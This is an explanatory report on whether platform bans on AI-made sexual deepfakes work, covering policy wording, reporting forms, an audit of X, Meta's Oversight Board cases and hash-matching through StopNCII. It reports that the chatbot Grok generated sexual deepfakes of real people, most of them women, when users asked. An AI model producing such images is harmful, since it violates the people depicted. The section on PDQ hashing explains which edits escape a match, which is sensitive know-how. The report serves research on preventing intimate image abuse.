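# How well platform bans on synthetic sexual imagery have worked

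## What did platforms ban, and how can we tell whether a ban works?

A sexual deepfake is a sexual or nude image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. The word began as a Reddit username, as Vice reported in *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018). Late in 2017, the user "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which software had put famous women's faces onto performers' bodies, and within weeks his admirers had their own forum. Making such a video then took some skill and a stock of footage. Now a nudify service (an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image) needs one photo and a few minutes. Most large platforms have banned sexual deepfakes since early 2018.

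Sexual deepfakes are the synthetic part of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means any intimate image shared without the consent of the person shown. Other NCII starts from something real, such as a picture sent to a partner, hidden camera footage or a stolen file. A deepfake requires only an image of someone's face, so a woman who has never taken an intimate photo can still be a target, and she may never find out. The difference also matters for enforcement. Someone whose private photo has leaked often has the original and knows what to look for, whereas the maker of a fake can produce new variants from the same source photo as fast as platforms remove the old ones. Harlan, Jo and Crockett (2026) raise this problem in *Mapping the Burden*, which compares seven platforms' rules and reporting systems.

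Most people shown in synthetic sexual imagery are women. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled public exchanges with Grok, the chatbot built into X (formerly Twitter), in February and March 2026. Where Grok had produced a sexual deepfake, 80.9% of the people targeted presented as feminine. Private individuals were targeted almost as often as celebrities (22.7% and 23.9% of targets). The skew towards women is stronger on model hosts, which are websites where users share AI models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) identified nearly 35,000 shared models adapted to depict one particular person, and 96% of them targeted women.

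This skew seems to come from the people who make and pay for the images, since nothing in the technology requires it. Harlan and colleagues describe the makers as overwhelmingly male and prone to calling what they do entertainment or a technical challenge. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, list money as a leading motive in earlier research, along with curiosity, power, revenge and the wish to demean or silence the victim. Sellers build for that market, and many nudify services target women in particular.

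This report mainly covers images of adults. Sexual images of children, real or synthetic, fall under separate criminal law, and companies usually handle them under separate rules. Discord, for example, limits its policy on intimate media to people over 18 and has a separate policy for minors. The separation isn't complete, since TikTok takes reports of both kinds through one dedicated form.

### The bans

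Reddit had already banned real non-consensual pornography by July 2015 (Fortune, 2015). Platforms' rules on fakes were unclear until the press began asking about them. The chat service Discord shut down a deepfake group on 26 January 2018 under its existing rule against revenge porn, reportedly after Business Insider contacted it (Sophos News, 2018). By 31 January the clip host Gfycat was removing deepfake videos, according to The Next Web's *Someone is finally purging the AI-made fake celebrity porn from Reddit* (2018). Twitter and Pornhub had announced bans by 7 February. Twitter allowed adult content, and still does under its new name, so its ban rested on an older rule against intimate media produced or distributed without the subject's consent.

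Reddit acted last, on 7 February. Until then, a single rule had covered both involuntary pornography and sexual content involving minors. Reddit split it in two and extended the rule on involuntary pornography to cover "depictions that have been faked" (quoted in Naked Security's *Deepfake porn videos banned by Reddit, Twitter, Pornhub*). The same day, it closed r/deepfakes, the forum of about 90,000 subscribers where the practice had spread. It also closed older forums whose members had for years used ordinary photo editing to paste celebrities' faces onto performers. Vice noted that members of r/deepfakes were already setting up elsewhere.

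These bans were largely promises to act once notified. Pornhub promised to remove non-consensual videos as soon as someone made it aware of them. Reddit told users it would rely on "first-party reports", meaning reports from the people depicted, according to The Week's *Deepfakes*. A company can fully keep such a promise while most of the material stays up.

The rules then spread from the sites that host images to the services around them. In September 2018 Google added "involuntary synthetic pornographic imagery" to the material that people could ask it to block from search results (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2019). Google later banned ads for services that create such images, with enforcement to start on 30 May 2024 (*Update to Inappropriate Content Policy (May 2024)*, 2024). By April 2026 both Apple and Google had rules against nudify apps in their stores, according to the Tech Transparency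 Project's *Dangerous by Design*. Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2026), in force since 15 July, bans apps that claim to undress people, even if the developer calls the app a prank. In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026) told developers in August that Google's reviewers must be able to reach every AI feature of an app, including those behind a paywall. AI tools now have rules as well, and xAI, which makes Grok, has its own reporting route for non-consensual intimate content.

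*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media policies, found that platforms had mostly added AI-generated material as a condition to their existing rules for users' posts. That explains why the bans depend on consent. Platforms often don't prohibit sexual images merely because AI made them. In 2023, Reddit explicitly exempted AI-generated sexual media of fictional people, htxt reported at the time.

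### How the wording differs

Three current policies show how far apart two bans on "the same thing" can be.

X's *Non-consensual nudity policy* (2026), dated August, is the broadest. It covers any content that "sexualizes or exposes" an identifiable real adult without explicit consent, including suggestive edits that stop short of nudity and failed attempts to generate such an image. For explicit material, X presumes that consent is missing unless there are clear signals of it, such as the person posting the image herself. For other material, reviewers who are unsure may limit the post's visibility and wait to hear from the person shown. X's rules were narrower in the spring of 2026, when Harlan and colleagues found that they referred to pictures "taken" without consent and did not explicitly mention AI.

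Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* policy bans an image only if it meets three conditions. It must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person must be nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose (AI-generated images count). There must also be a sign that consent is lacking, which can be a vengeful caption, a police record, a news story or a report from the person depicted. Without such a sign, a convincing fake with a neutral caption can stay up. The private-setting condition is also awkward to apply to an image that was not taken with a camera.

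Google defines non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as creating or distributing intimate or sexually explicit imagery, including fakes, without consent. People can withdraw consent they gave earlier. To remove a fake from search results, Google requires that the person be identifiable, that the content falsely show them nude or in a sexually explicit situation, and that it was distributed without their consent.

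X's rule plainly covers an AI edit that puts a stranger in a holiday photo into more revealing clothes. Google's test for search results may not. Under Meta's rule, the answer depends on how little the clothing covers or how the person is posed, and then on whether anyone supplies a sign that consent was missing. Such edits are common. In the Grok sample, 60.4% of the deepfake conversations involved making a person's appearance more revealing and 42.2% involved removing clothing or increasing nudity; some involved both. A company that counts only nudity will report a smaller problem, and a better record of dealing with it, than one that counts sexualisation.

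### Four yardsticks

The removal rate is the share of reported images that a platform takes down within a stated time. Outsiders can measure it by reporting images and checking whether and when they are removed. Companies publish similar figures, but these seldom measure exactly the same thing. Harlan and colleagues report that Reddit took action on 49.7% of 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025. This is not quite a removal rate, because some reports will have been mistaken or duplicates, and the figure does not show how long Reddit took.

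The detection rate is the share of all banned images on a platform that the platform finds, whether or not anyone reports them. This is a much harder test because the total includes images that nobody has noticed.

Recurrence is the share of removed images that reappear, through the same account or a different one. It may matter as much as the first removal to the person depicted, who has to find and report the image again each time.

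Total activity is the amount of posting, requesting and making of synthetic sexual imagery across the whole web, including activity that a ban displaces to other sites. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro track it through weekly counts of new posts, new contributors and new requests on several sites at once, and ask whether a shock suppresses the activity or only relocates it.

A platform can remove nearly all the sexual deepfakes that people report and still leave most of the deepfakes it hosts online. Suppose a platform hosts 1,000 sexual deepfakes, and people report one in five. If the platform removes 95% of the 200 reported images, it removes 190, or 19% of the total. The share removed through reports is the share reported multiplied by the removal rate, so even removing every reported image would eliminate only 20%. If people reported 40% of the images and the removal rate stayed at 95%, the platform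 would remove 38%.

Suppose users then upload 50 of the 190 removed images to the platform again and post a different 100 of them on another site. The recurrence rate is 26%. The platform holds 860 of the original 1,000 images, and 960 are available across the two sites. The company can truthfully report a 95% removal rate, although the ban has reduced the number of available images by 4%.

This calculation counts every image equally, so it can understate or overstate the benefit of removals. If people mostly report widely seen images, removing 19% of the images might prevent well over 19% of the views. But an image of a schoolteacher that circulates among forty acquaintances would add little to a count of views, though it may harm her more than a fake of a film star harms the star. Speed also matters, because by the second day most of the audience has already seen the image.

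A measure can make synthetic sexual images harder to find without removing them from the web. Higham (2024), in *How we're addressing explicit fake content in Search*, reported that changes to Google Search's ranking had cut exposure to explicit image results by over 70% on searches that sought such fakes and included people's names. But Google warns people whose removal requests succeed that the content ["may still exist on the web"](S27), either on the page that hosts it or through other search engines.

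Google also looks for duplicates of a removed image and takes them out of its results, which helps keep the image from reappearing in Search but not elsewhere.

None of the four yardsticks counts material removed by mistake. Between October and December 2025, users appealed against 894,000 of Meta's actions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored 750,000 of the items, according to Harlan and colleagues. These figures cover much more than NCII, so they don't give an error rate for deepfakes. But they do show how a company could easily raise its removal rate by also taking down a lot of lawful material.

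### Why nobody knows the total

Two of the measures, detection and total activity, require knowing how much of this material exists, and nobody does. Much of it moves through private groups and encrypted messages that researchers, and often the company itself, cannot see. Many victims do not know that an image exists. Others know but do not report it, out of shame or because they do not expect a report to help.

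Companies' published counts do little to fill this gap. Of the seven platforms that Harlan and colleagues compared, only X and Reddit reported non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) as a separate category. The others counted it under broader headings such as "Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity", which mix consensual and non-consensual material. The Take It Down Act, a US law on NCII enacted in May 2025, does not require platforms to publish NCII figures.

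The hardest problem is that an image does not show whether the person in it consented. The same picture can be a performer's own work on one page and abuse on another. X says it judges context for this reason, since it allows consensual adult content and nudity alone does not show that a post breaks its rules. Higham describes distinguishing an actor's real nude scene from a fake of the same actor as a technical challenge for search engines. Even if they could do this, they would still not know whether the person in a synthetic image had agreed to it. Any automated count of sexual deepfakes therefore includes guesses about facts that the image does not show.

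Sampling is the best substitute, though it has limits. For their study of Grok, Fontana and colleagues collected just over 2 million public conversations and found 51,477 in which Grok had generated an image. Using human annotators and an AI model that reads text and images, they identified about 1,500 conversations that had ended in a sexual deepfake. That puts prevalence, the share of posted or viewed material that is banned, at between 2.94% and 3.05% of the image conversations they could analyse, but at less than 0.1% of all 2 million conversations. Neither figure covers fakes that people made with other tools and then uploaded to X. The images in another 1,436 conversations would no longer load, possibly because X had removed some of them, so moderation may have erased part of the evidence.

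Researchers can avoid some of this by measuring change instead of the total. If posting in a deepfake forum rises or falls after a ban while comparable forums hold steady, the difference is some evidence of the ban's effect, even though nobody knows how many images exist. The method works only on sites researchers can watch, so they can't distinguish a user who has moved from a public forum to a private chat from one who has stopped.

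## When someone reports a sexual deepfake, is it removed?

Few outsiders have measured removal rates by reporting images themselves. The limited evidence suggests that whether an image is removed depends heavily on who reports it and which form they use. Most of this evidence predates 19 May 2026, when the Take It Down Act began requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate imagery within 48 hours of a valid request.

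### What the person depicted has to do

A victim has to find the image before she can report it. The US anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN, in *How To Report & Remove Non-Consensual Intimate Images (NCII) Online*, advises victims to save evidence and then, in most cases, to report to the platform where the content appears. Searching for the image carries some risk. Harlan and colleagues point out that repeated searches can push it up in search results and feeds. If an abusive partner has put spyware on her phone, he may also learn that she is looking.

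The best account of what happens after a report comes from *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury* (Li, Kennon and colleagues, 2025), which is based on interviews with 13 US adults between April and August 2025 about their attempts to report nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII). The cases it describes in detail began with real photos, and some went back more than a decade. Everyone interviewed had at least started a report, so people who gave up before that are not included. The sample is too small to estimate a removal rate, but the interviews show where reports go wrong.

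One participant lost control of nude photos in a Snapchat breach and no longer had copies. To report the photos to Google, they had to go back to the sites that hosted them, take screenshots, submit those and delete them again. They did this five more times as reports failed or the sites put the photos back up. People shown in deepfakes also have no copies to submit at first, because they never had the images.

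Someone reporting a sexual deepfake has to choose a category. Harlan and colleagues went through the reporting process on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search between February and May 2026, and found little consistency. Reddit lists "Non-consensual intimate media" among its main options. Facebook and Instagram place it under bullying or under adult content and nudity. Snapchat's closest option concerns nudes that someone has leaked or is threatening to leak, which fits fabricated images poorly. TikTok has an option called "Misinformation or AI-generated content", which is meant for misleading posts, but someone reporting a deepfake could easily pick it by mistake. Snapchat also asks people to report twice, once in the app and once through a web form.

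Most of these menus allow only one choice, though the abuse often breaks several rules at once. An impersonator on Instagram used one interviewee's stolen erotic photos to solicit sex from their followers. The interviewee had to decide whether to report this as impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content, and searched online to find out which worked best. They reported the account every day and asked friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled it for three days.

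People reporting a deepfake must then describe it and provide proof. In 2024, X's form for non-consensual nudity required a name, an email address, an official ID, a signature and a link to the post. Character limits left some interviewees room for only two sentences. Reddit doesn't accept screenshots as evidence. Sensible steps people take to protect themselves can also make reporting harder. One young woman had blocked and unblocked the man who was threatening her, and Reddit then would not let her report him. On Discord, she had deleted his messages because she could not bear to see them, so she no longer had the evidence she needed to report him.

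After a report, none of the seven platforms gave Harlan and colleagues a clear timeline or a way to ask follow-up questions. Meta promised a review "as quickly as possible", and X promised to notify the reporter after a few days.

While TikTok and X review a report, they hide the post from the person who reported it, but everyone else can still see it. Snapchat tells reporters that it will take no action until it has reviewed the content, and Meta, Reddit and Google don't explain what they do in the meantime. X's 2023 policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" presents reducing a post's visibility as a middle course between leaving it up and taking it down, but hiding a post from one person barely reduces its visibility. The person who reported it may also think that X has removed the image.

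Harlan and colleagues want platforms to take a reported image down at once, check it afterwards and restore it if the report was wrong. One of the interviewees asked for much the same. Her photo had stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by the time Tumblr removed it, people had downloaded and shared it too widely for the removal to help. This approach would harm lawful posters, above all adult performers, whose images a hostile user could get taken down with false reports. Most people would lose little from a hold of a few hours, but performers who live off such images would need a quick way to get them back, and the Take It Down Act does not require platforms to offer an appeal.

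Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Refuge, a UK domestic abuse charity, in which over half of those who reported intimate image abuse got no reply from the platform. About 41% had reported content more than three times to try to get one.

A platform's refusal to remove content is hard to contest. Instagram told one woman interviewed by Li and colleagues that accounts using her nude photos as a profile picture and sending her slurs did not break its rules. Other participants got automated messages with no way to appeal. The reporting process took hours for some participants and two to three years for one, and two were still reporting their images when they were interviewed. Platforms responded faster to lawyers, but few participants had one.

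Companies have known about these obstacles for years. According to Facebook's *A Research-Based Approach to Protecting Intimate Images* (2019), the company had interviewed victims and their advocates in countries including Kenya, Denmark and the UK about the barriers they faced when reporting.

### Fifty test images on X

An experiment can separate the effect of the reporting route from the particulars of each case, which interviews can't do. Several of the same researchers, based at the University of Michigan, had already run one. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-made nude images on X, reported 25 as copyright infringement and 25 as non-consensual nudity, and compared the outcomes.

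To avoid harming anyone, they generated pictures of five fictional women, nude from the waist up, and made ten copies of each. Image generators sometimes reproduce a real face from their training data, so the team ran every picture through facial recognition and reverse image search and kept only faces that matched nobody. They chose X over Reddit partly because volunteers moderate Reddit and would have had to look at the images. They did nothing to promote the posts, which drew about eight views each in three weeks.

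Ten new, nearly identical accounts each posted the five pictures once. The team then waited at least ten days in case X found the images on its own. They reported the posts of five accounts as non-consensual nudity, writing as the woman in the picture. A week later they reported the posts of the other five accounts as copyright infringement, writing as the owner of the photo. They reported each post separately through X's web forms and monitored the posts for 21 days.

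X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours. The quickest removal took about 13 hours, and the average was 20.3. X removed none of the images in the nudity group within three weeks. It temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and emailed them about the complaint. It neither suspended nor notified the other five, although its policy at the time was to immediately and permanently suspend anyone who originally posted non-consensual nudity.

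| | Reported as copyright infringement | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Removed within 21 days | 25 | 0 |
| Average time to removal | 20.3 hours | none removed |
| Accounts suspended | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The sample is small, and the number of independent decisions is probably smaller still. X took down the copies of each picture within minutes of one another, so it may have made about five decisions per group rather than 25. If the 25 nudity reports were independent, zero removals would be unlikely with a true removal rate above about 11%. If there were only five decisions, the true rate could be as high as 45%. Even then, the difference between the two reporting routes is unlikely to be chance, because a split of five removals against none would occur less than 1% of the time if the route made no difference.

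The ID requirement is a bigger obstacle than the sample size to applying the result to real victims. X's nudity form listed an official ID among the required information, and a fictional woman has none. Li and colleagues do not discuss this among their limitations. If X set the reports aside because they lacked an ID, real people who could supply one may have fared better. However, X never asked for an ID, though in a pretest it did ask for more information when a copyright notice was too brief. That request led the team to lengthen its copyright notices, so the two groups of reports differed in how detailed they were as well as in legal basis.

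The audit has other limits, most of which the team acknowledges. It covered one platform for about four weeks, and every woman in the pictures was young and white. The posts had almost no audience, and a deepfake that was spreading fast might have drawn more reports and a quicker response. There seems to be no published repeat on X or any other platform. Hindi (2026) gave the original results in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?*, a University of Michigan article from the day the 48-hour duty took effect, and said that formal publication would follow in October. The audit's zero result describes X in 2024, before the duty existed. It shouldn't be generalized to the whole industry, since Reddit acted on about half of the reports it received in early 2025.

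### Why the copyright notices worked

The pictures and the accounts were nearly the same in both groups, but federal law backed only the copyright reports. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a platform from copyright claims over what its users upload if it promptly removes material after a valid notice. A platform that ignores the notice can lose this protection and be sued for damages. In 2024 no federal law put platforms under similar pressure over NCII. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected them from most liability for users' posts, so a platform that ignored a report of non-consensual nudity broke only its own rules.

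The DMCA also makes removal the safe choice when a platform is unsure. The sender of a notice declares under penalty of perjury that they are authorized to act for the copyright owner, and can owe damages for a knowing misrepresentation, so the sender bears most of the risk of a false claim. This may explain why X checked so little that it accepted 25 notices on behalf of women who did not exist.

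Another possible explanation is that X had more staff or better software for copyright complaints. X received more than 150,000 DMCA notices in a year, so it must have had an efficient way to process them. The audit can't distinguish this from fear of liability, though X would have had much less reason to build such a system without the legal risk. Li told Hindi that "Legal pressure works; platform goodwill doesn't." One test of one platform can't support a rule that broad, but it is strong evidence about X. Li also warned that a law requiring fast removal could lead platforms to remove lawful material too.

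Many victims cannot use copyright, because the copyright in a photo normally belongs to the person who took it. A woman can send a notice if a former partner leaks her nude selfie, but usually not if he leaks a video he filmed of her. A deepfake is harder still, because the person depicted did not make it. X's copyright form required a link to the original work, which may be an ordinary picture that a friend or a school photographer took. If the fake was made from her own selfie, she may have a claim through the selfie.

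Even victims who own the copyright take a risk by using it. X's form required a street address, and X passed the whole complaint, including the sender's full name and address, to the user who had posted the image. An anonymous harasser would learn where his target lives. Firms will send notices for victims, but many can't afford the fee. Some copyright scholars also object to using copyright to protect sexual privacy because they think it would distort the law.

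In pretests by Li and colleagues, a successful notice led X to remove only the reported copy of a picture, even when the same account had posted an identical one. If thirty copies of a fake were circulating, the person depicted would have to find and report each one. StopNCII is meant to reduce that work by letting adults share fingerprints of their images with partner platforms.

### Reports that nobody read

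On Meta's platforms, the best-documented failures happened before any person looked at the report. They became public through the Oversight Board, a panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. Its *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) covers two contrasting cases.

In the first case, an Instagram account that shared only AI-made or manipulated pictures of Indian women posted a nude image resembling an Indian public figure. A user reported it as pornography. Nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so Meta's system closed it automatically. The user appealed, and the system closed the appeal too. Meta left the image up until the Board took up the case, then decided that this had been a mistake and removed it. Meta later disabled the account.

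The second image, which resembled an American public figure, was posted in a Facebook group for AI creations. Meta's system removed it automatically because it matched a picture in Meta's bank of banned images. Another user had posted the identical picture earlier, and Meta had added it to the bank after its specialists judged that it broke the rules. When the Oversight Board asked why the Indian woman's image wasn't in the bank, Meta replied that it had relied on news reports to add the American one and that there had been none in the Indian case. The Board objected that most victims are not in the public eye. News reports will rarely prompt Meta to add images of people such as schoolteachers or students.

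The Board selects its cases, so these two don't show how often Meta closes a report unread. The Board said it did not yet have enough information on this and asked Meta to assess the risk.

Meta has since changed its rules, but only in part. In May 2024, while the cases were pending, it clarified that its ban on adult nudity covers all photorealistic imagery, and that it presumes an image is photorealistic when this is unclear. The nudity rule does not depend on consent, so an explicit deepfake with a neutral caption should now be removed as nudity even if nothing shows that the person objected. Meta's bullying policy also bans sexualised manipulated images regardless of consent, including near-nude and sexually suggestive fakes. For images that neither rule covers, such as some that show a woman in lingerie in a private setting, Meta still requires a sign that consent was missing before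 it removes them.

The bullying policy called such images "derogatory sexualized photoshop". The Board also wanted Meta to replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual", replace "photoshop" with a broader term, and move the ban into its policy on adult sexual exploitation. It asked Meta to treat signs that an image was AI-made as evidence of missing consent, and in such cases to drop the requirement that the image be non-commercial or from a private setting. The exploitation policy now states that it includes AI-generated imagery, but the Board had to repeat its request about "derogatory" and "photoshop" in a later decision, *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*. By then, an image had to be both non-commercial and from a private setting, whereas in 2024 either had been enough.

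That later case began in September 2025, when an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a tight dress, with her underwear briefly visible. Meta's automated system flagged the video the next day, but nobody reviewed it. Two users then reported it and one appealed, but again nobody reviewed it. The user who appealed told the Board that the video was an AI-made impersonation of a friend, who had already closed her account. After the Board took up the case, Meta's specialists decided that the video broke no rule, but restricted it to adults. The Board overturned that decision.

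In its defence, Meta said that it had no sign the woman was a real person, and that it would have removed the video if she had reported it herself. Meta does not generally act on reports from other people who say they speak for the person depicted, because it can't verify them at scale and fears that false claims would lead it to remove images that consenting adults had shared. This fear is reasonable, since X accepted copyright notices from people who did not exist. But the policy leaves the burden of reporting on the person depicted, who may not know that the video exists or may have left the platform to get away from it.

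The Oversight Board proposed that Meta let users name trusted friends or relatives in advance who could report for them, and that it add a separate reporting category worldwide for AI-made sexual impersonation. Named contacts would address much of Meta's concern about verification, but they might not have helped the woman in this case, who no longer had an account.

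## How much does hash-matching stop?

When Li and colleagues got X to remove a picture in their pretests, an identical copy on the same account stayed up. Platforms use hash-matching to catch such copies. Once a platform has identified a banned image, it stores a short digital fingerprint of it, called a hash, and compares the hash of each new upload with its list, so it can catch further copies without another report. Meta used hash-matching to remove the fake image of the American public figure in the Oversight Board's case.

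Hash-matching only works if somebody has already found a copy of the image. That is reasonable to expect with a leaked photo that people keep reposting, but much less so with sexual deepfakes, because their makers can produce a new image in minutes and the person shown may never see it.

### How a picture becomes 256 bits

The simplest hashes are cryptographic. MD5, a common one, turns a file of any size into 128 bits that depend on every byte of the file. Saving a photo again at slightly lower quality leaves the picture looking the same but gives it a completely different MD5 hash. A match is therefore almost never a mistake, which is why *Advances in Hashing for Counterterrorism* (2023) credits these hashes with very high precision. The report comes from GIFCT, an industry body through which companies share hashes of terrorist material. But many platforms compress pictures when users upload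 them, so someone who downloads a photo from one site and posts it on another may avoid a match without meaning to.

Perceptual hashes depend on what a picture looks like. The best documented is PDQ, which Facebook (now Meta) released publicly in August 2019 along with a similar tool for video. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) explains that the company built both to work across billions of posts and hoped smaller companies would adopt them. Microsoft's older PhotoDNA does much the same job, but Microsoft has not published how it works.

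PDQ first discards the colour and shrinks the picture to a 64 by 64 grid of grey squares, so small print and skin texture largely disappear. It then describes this small picture as a sum of wave patterns, some broad (such as dark on the left fading to light on the right) and some fine, and gives each pattern a number for its strength. PDQ keeps 256 of these numbers, all for fairly broad patterns, and finds their median. The hash is 256 bits, with a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because the hash of a nearly blank image means little.

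A platform compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their hashes. Meta's documentation recommends treating a difference of 31 bits or fewer, about 12% of the hash, as a match.

Suppose the median is 6 and four of the 256 numbers are 40, −12, 9 and 25. They become the bits 1, 0, 1 and 1. Someone then reposts the photo at lower quality, which shifts the four numbers to 38, −11, 5 and 26 but leaves the median at 6. The bits are now 1, 0, 0 and 1. Only the third flipped, because 9 was close to the median and the others were not. If 14 of the hash's 256 bits flip, the platform still finds a match. If someone crops the photo so heavily that the broad pattern of light and dark moves, perhaps 70 bits flip, and the platform misses the copy.

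Two unrelated pictures differ at about 128 positions, since about half the bits agree by chance. If the bits were independent coin tosses, a chance difference of 31 or fewer would be about 12 standard deviations below that average and would practically never occur. Real photos are less varied, because many have a bright background and a figure in the middle. Accidental matches are therefore more common than this calculation implies, and a platform with billions of uploads will get some. Lowering the threshold reduces accidental matches and so improves precision (the share of matches that are correct), but it also lowers recall (the share of altered copies that the platform catches).

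Researchers have tested PDQ and other perceptual hashes on sets of up to a million images, comparing originals with altered versions. The hashes work well after changes that happen routinely online, such as compression and resizing, but much worse when an edit rearranges the picture or removes a large part of it. These tests measure only the algorithm. How much a platform catches also depends on its matching threshold, what its users upload and, above all, which images are on its list.

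### One case through StopNCII

Meta and some other companies keep private lists of images they have already removed. The main shared list for intimate images of adults is StopNCII, which Meta developed with SWGfL, a British online safety charity. SWGfL has run it since December 2021.

Suppose a woman discovers that a former colleague has posted a fake nude of her, and she has saved a copy. On StopNCII's website, she confirms that the image is intimate and shows her when she was over 18. She then selects up to 20 files, and her browser calculates their hashes, using PDQ or PhotoDNA for photos and MD5 for videos. The files never leave her device, and she can delete them once they are hashed. She receives a case number and a PIN, which SWGfL cannot recover if she loses them.

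SWGfL passes the hashes to its partner platforms, which compare them with what users upload. A partner that finds a match reviews the picture under its own policy and decides what to do. StopNCII accepts pictures of people in their underwear as well as nudes, so a partner whose rules cover only nudity could confirm a match and leave the picture up. The woman can follow her case online, although updates may take three to five days, according to StopNCII's *FAQ*. If she withdraws the case, partners may go on enforcing their rules against the image.

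StopNCII requires much less from victims than the reporting forms that Li and colleagues studied. It does not require a name, an ID or a link to each post. SWGfL also gives existing hashes to each platform that joins later, so one submission can protect a victim there too. People who were under 18 in an image have to use a separate service called Take It Down, which shares its name with the US law.

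### Two million hashes and far fewer matches

StopNCII had received more than 434,000 hashes after two years, a rise of nearly 1,000% in 2023, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org*. That rise implies a total of about 40,000 at the end of 2022. The total passed one million by early 2025. In November 2025, the Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported two million hashes from over 785,000 cases.

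The list of partners has grown more slowly. By late 2023 it included Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat's parent company, Reddit, Bumble, OnlyFans and Aylo, which owns Pornhub. Microsoft's search engine Bing joined in 2024. Engadget's *Microsoft joins coalition to scrub revenge and deepfake porn from Bing* noted then that Google had not joined, but Google Search has since adopted the hashes. Bluesky, the subscription site F2F and a moderation company, SafetyKit, joined in late 2025. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* announced that the company had extended matching from Bing to its other consumer services, including the free version of Teams. The partners named in the 2023 and 2025 announcements do not include X or Telegram, though those were not full lists.

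OnlyFans needed about 80 hours of engineering time to start hash-matching and four or five hours a month to maintain the system, so the work required does not explain why the list is so short.

The number of confirmed matches is a closer measure of what StopNCII has achieved than the number of hashes, which shows how many images people want blocked. By the end of August 2025, StopNCII held 1,850,816 hashes, and SWGfL had counted 37,772 confirmed matches, meaning cases in which a partner agreed that an upload broke its rules and blocked it. That is about one match for every 49 hashes, though a single hash can produce many matches.

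A low ratio does not necessarily mean failure. Many people create hashes as a precaution because someone is threatening to post their pictures, and if that person never does, there is nothing to match. The count may also be incomplete. OnlyFans started matching images before it built the connection that reports matches to StopNCII, so a partner can evidently block images without SWGfL knowing. But the ratio could also be low because the images are circulating on sites that do not check the list.

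Reddit acted on about 68,000 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025. Several reports may have concerned the same post, so this figure isn't exactly comparable with StopNCII's. Still, reports to one platform seem to have led to more enforcement in six months than StopNCII recorded across all its partners in nearly four years.

Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports that the company had acted on 268,899 images in Bing's image search by the end of August 2024. That is seven times the number of confirmed matches SWGfL counted across the scheme a year later, so the two counts must measure different things. SWGfL counts uploads that a platform blocked, whereas Bing indexes images from all over the web, including sites that have never joined StopNCII, and may find the same image in dozens of places. Many of the images people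 had hashed may already have been circulating widely, mostly outside the scheme. Bing can remove such an image from its results, but not from the site that hosts it.

The removal rate of over 90% that often appears alongside StopNCII's numbers belongs to the Revenge Porn Helpline, another SWGfL service, whose staff report images to websites by hand. According to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*, the Helpline has reported more than 450,000 images since 2015 and got over 90% of them removed. In 2025 it reported 20,841 images for that year's clients and 4,165 for earlier ones. Over 94% had come down by the time of the report, leaving up to about 1,500 online. Mortimer does not say how long the removals took.

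The Helpline's record shows that experienced people can get far better results from reporting than most of the victims interviewed by Li and colleagues got alone. But it provides little evidence about deepfakes, because the Helpline received only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images in 2025 and 58 the year before. Mortimer writes that these figures do not reflect the likely scale of the harm, because victims are often unaware that such images exist.

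No one can calculate StopNCII's detection rate, because the number of banned images on its partners' platforms is unknown. SWGfL estimates that about 369,000 women in the UK experience intimate image abuse each year. It multiplied the share of women who experience gender-based violence in a year (8.3%, a police figure) by the share of such cases involving intimate images (17%, from the charity Refuge). At the Helpline's average of 8.6 images per victim, that comes to about 3.2 million images a year. The estimate is rough, since the two organisations may define the violence differently, and women who contact a helpline may have more images online than most victims. Even if it is ten times too high, there would be about 1.3 million images from the UK alone over four years, the same period in which people worldwide created two million hashes.

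### What gets past the match

The largest gap in hash-matching is images that nobody has hashed. SWGfL lets only the person shown in a deepfake hash it, and she needs access to the file, so a woman who has never seen the fake can't start. Survivors made a similar complaint about real images in STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short, survivors say*. One of them, Zoe, described women who suspect that someone drugged, raped and filmed them and now feel they must search the internet for the pictures.

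Platforms could close part of this gap by sharing the hashes of images they have removed. At StopNCII's fourth anniversary in November 2025, Meta's head of women's safety told SWGfL that the company would soon start doing this. According to Mortimer, the UK's Crime and Policing Act now requires the hashing of non-consensual intimate images, the sharing of those hashes across the industry, and a register of confirmed images. If one platform found a deepfake, these arrangements could protect the victim on other platforms even if she never learned of it.

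Hash-matching may miss a new fake made from the same photo. A perceptual hash describes the layout of light and dark in a picture, not the identity of the person in it. If the maker puts the same face on a different body in a different room, the new picture shares almost nothing with the old one. If a nudify service runs twice on one photo, the pose, framing and background may all stay the same, so the two fakes might be close enough to match. But the innocent original might match too if the body fills only a small part of the frame. Published tests have concentrated on ordinary edits and do not seem to have settled whether such images would match.

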